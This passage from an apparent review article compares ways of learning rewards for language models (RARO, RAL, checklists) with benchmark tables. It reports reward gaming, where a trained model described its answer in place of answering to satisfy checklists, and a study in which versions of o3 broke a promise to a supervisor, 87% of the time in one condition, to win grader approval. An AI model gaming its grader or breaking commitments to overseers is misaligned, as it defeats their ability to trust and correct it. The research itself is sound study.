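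The table compares RARO with plain fine-tuning on the same examples. The last column shows reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers. The puzzles, which require combining four numbers to make 24, used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the other tasks used a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Before training | Fine-tuning | RARO | True checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles, % correct | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
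| Mathematics problems, % correct | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poems, % preferred to the expert's | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | none exists |

Poetry is the only one of these tasks without a checkable answer. The examples were about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt to fit each one, such as a request for free verse about a child's fragmented memory of a father leaving. GPT-5 also judged the results. It chose RARO's poem over the published one in 64 of 256 cases, and the fine-tuned model's poem over the published one in 15.

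That is a large improvement, but it depends on GPT-5's preferences, and the model would need a score of 50% to match the published poets. The critic seems to be a weaker judge of poems than of mathematics. When Cai and colleagues had the trained model write several answers and the critic pick the best in a knockout tournament, accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 57.5% to 68.4%, but the win rate for poems stayed at 25.0%.

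Training on poems was also less stable, and rewards rose and fell repeatedly. Cai and colleagues say these swings might be harmful, or might reflect real ambiguity, because several styles can be equally good. They also couldn't extract a clear set of standards from the critic, even though its output includes written explanations of its verdicts. The answers it picked could be very different at different stages of training.

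### Quality or mere resemblance

A judge that learns to recognise example answers might rely on formatting or favourite words and ignore whether the answer is right. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* that these superficial features stop helping the judge once the writer has copied them, so the judge then has to find deeper differences.

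The method, RAL, uses a separate language model as the judge. The judge receives the prompt and the final answer, but not the reasoning. The writer's only reward is the probability the judge gives that the answer is a reference answer. To stop the judge from getting too far ahead of the writer, the program skips most of the judge's updates while the judge's recent accuracy is above a threshold.

Bou and colleagues first tested RAL on tasks with exact answers, hiding the checker during training. On multiplying four-digit numbers, training with judges of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters gave about the same accuracy as training with the true checker. On a programming version of the number puzzles, a 32-billion-parameter judge gave better results than the checker, although this took 4,000 steps.

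Larger judges gave better rewards in these experiments, whereas Ye and colleagues found that a larger discriminator didn't help and sometimes hurt. RAL's rule for skipping updates may explain the difference, since it prevents a strong judge from separating the two sets of answers too easily, but neither paper tests this explanation.

Exact answers suit this kind of training because a number has almost no style to copy. *Right in the Right Way* found the opposite result with Python bug fixes, which have plenty of style. A discriminator trained on human fixes led the language model to make small, human-like edits, but the share of working fixes didn't rise. The text shows how large an edit is, but someone usually has to run the program to tell whether the edit is correct. Adding a reward for passing the tests raised the share of working fixes from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small.

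The same paper also trained a model to write stories, using 25,000 highly rated ones from Reddit. In place of the tests, a language model compared each new story with a human one. The discriminator received only short descriptions of the stories, so it couldn't rely on formatting or wording. According to a different, stronger judge, the writing model's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the comparisons alone also raised the win rate, but the stories became less varied and less like human ones. With the discriminator alone, the stories kept their human-like features but won less often.

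The prompts in RAL's experiments with scientific writing are closer to vague instructions. In one experiment, every prompt asked for a credible research paper abstract, while all the examples came from medicine and biology. The writer learned to produce varied biomedical abstracts, so the examples supplied a condition that the instruction left out. But the method would have done the same if the examples had been biomedical by accident, much as a reward model for tidy rooms could learn to require open curtains if all its examples happened to have them.

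In the other experiment, the writer received only the title of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health and had to write a plausible abstract. Scientists and language-model judges found RAL's abstracts harder to tell from real ones than abstracts by leading general-purpose models. This shows that the writer matched the genre very well, but not that the proposed research was any good, since some real abstracts describe weak proposals and a convincing imitation can describe an experiment that would fail.

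Choosing better examples addresses part of this problem. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) learns a reward that ranks published papers, prize-winning fiction and peer-reviewed encyclopedia articles above text from current models. It argues that ratings from non-experts can't certify expert quality, whereas editors and prize juries have already done so. But these texts differ from a model's in authorship as well as quality, so a reward could come to favour signs of human writing that are unrelated to how good it is.

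### Turning each prompt into a checklist

The other approach is to write the requirements down, much as the BEHAVIOR-1K team did for household activities, but with a language model doing the work. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a program that does this for 130,000 prompts from real conversations:

1. Small models answer the prompt, which produces answers of varying quality.
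2. A 72-billion-parameter model lists the ways an answer could fail, as yes-or-no questions, and gives each question a weight from 0 to 100.
3. The same large model scores two new answers on every question, from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times per question, and the program averages the scores.
4. If code can settle a question, such as whether a word appears, the program runs that code and averages its result with the model's score.
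5. The weighted average of the scores determines which answer is better, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the other.

For example, the checklist for a request to use "dense" in a sentence has one question about whether the word appears (weight 100) and another about whether the sentence is coherent and grammatical (weight 75). An answer that scores 100 and 20 on these questions gets (100 × 100 + 75 × 20) / 175, or about 66.

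The weak answers in step 1 helped define what counts as success, as examples of failure did in AGILE. When the large model wrote checklists from the prompt alone, the trained model met every constraint in 72.8% of cases on FollowBench, a test of detailed instructions. When the large model also saw the weak answers, that figure rose to 75.3%.

The next table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether answers obey stated constraints, and the other two benchmarks measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers in general conversation.

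| Training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the large model's answers | 66.9 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| The large model as judge, without checklists | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork, a reward model trained on preferences | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

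Checklists were the only method to improve every score. The same large model gave much less useful rewards without a checklist, so the gain comes from the specific questions, not just from a stronger judge. But the paper's title is too strong, because Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, perhaps because general conversation depends more on qualities that nobody thinks to list. The study also didn't test a reward learned from example answers, so it can't show whether checklists beat GAD or RARO.

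A model can exploit a checklist too. In early experiments, the trained model sometimes described what its answer would cover instead of answering, which apparently satisfied the checklist questions. After noticing this, the researchers added a question to every checklist about whether the response directly addressed the request in a suitable tone.

### What examples and checklists can each express

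A checklist can include a condition that no example illustrates. One line can forbid a letter from mentioning a patient's name, whereas a collection of good letters would show that rule only by the absence of names, which a discriminator might never notice. A checklist can also separate what matters from what is just common. For example, it can require an abstract to report a result but leave the subject open. Users can also delete a requirement they disagree with, which isn't possible with a preference spread across a critic's billions of weights.

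Examples can convey qualities that people recognise but can't put into words, such as the rhythm of a good line of verse. They can also convey how often something should happen. A checklist scores each story separately, so a writer could get full marks a thousand times with the same plot. A discriminator would learn that this plot is far more common in the writer's stories than in human ones, and the writer's reward for using it would fall. The same effect kept AGILE's ideal agent moving its square from corner to corner, but it is useful when someone wants many different stories.

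The two approaches can work together. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a language model compares several of a teacher's answers with the student's current ones and describes, in plain words, criteria that the student isn't meeting. Another model then scores the student's answers on those criteria. The criteria still leave out whatever the first model fails to notice or can't describe.

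### Models that aim to please the grader

Even a good reward doesn't determine what a capable model learns to pursue. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. They trained copies of the model on invented documents in which its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers favoured the opposite, and trained other copies on documents with the positions swapped. Later stages sided more with the grader, while documents about conflicts between other parties changed the model's behaviour comparatively little. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish its task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late version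 broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% after training on documents in which it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The evidence comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks.

The study matters for any learned judge, whether it uses examples, checklists or human preferences. A writer that follows the instruction can earn the same reward as one that works out what the judge will approve, so a high score doesn't show which of them training has produced. The two behave differently when the judge is wrong or absent. Updating the judge with the writer's latest answers can correct particular mistakes, but a writer that aims at the judge's approval can adapt to the corrected judge too.

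Højmark and colleagues didn't study rewards learned from examples, and the models trained with GAD, RARO and RAL are much smaller than o3, so it doesn't follow that training on example answers makes models seek reward. A judge that keeps changing might be harder for a writer to model than a fixed grader, or it might give the writer more practice at modelling judges. Højmark and colleagues' method could test this by comparing early and late stages of a writer trained against a discriminator.
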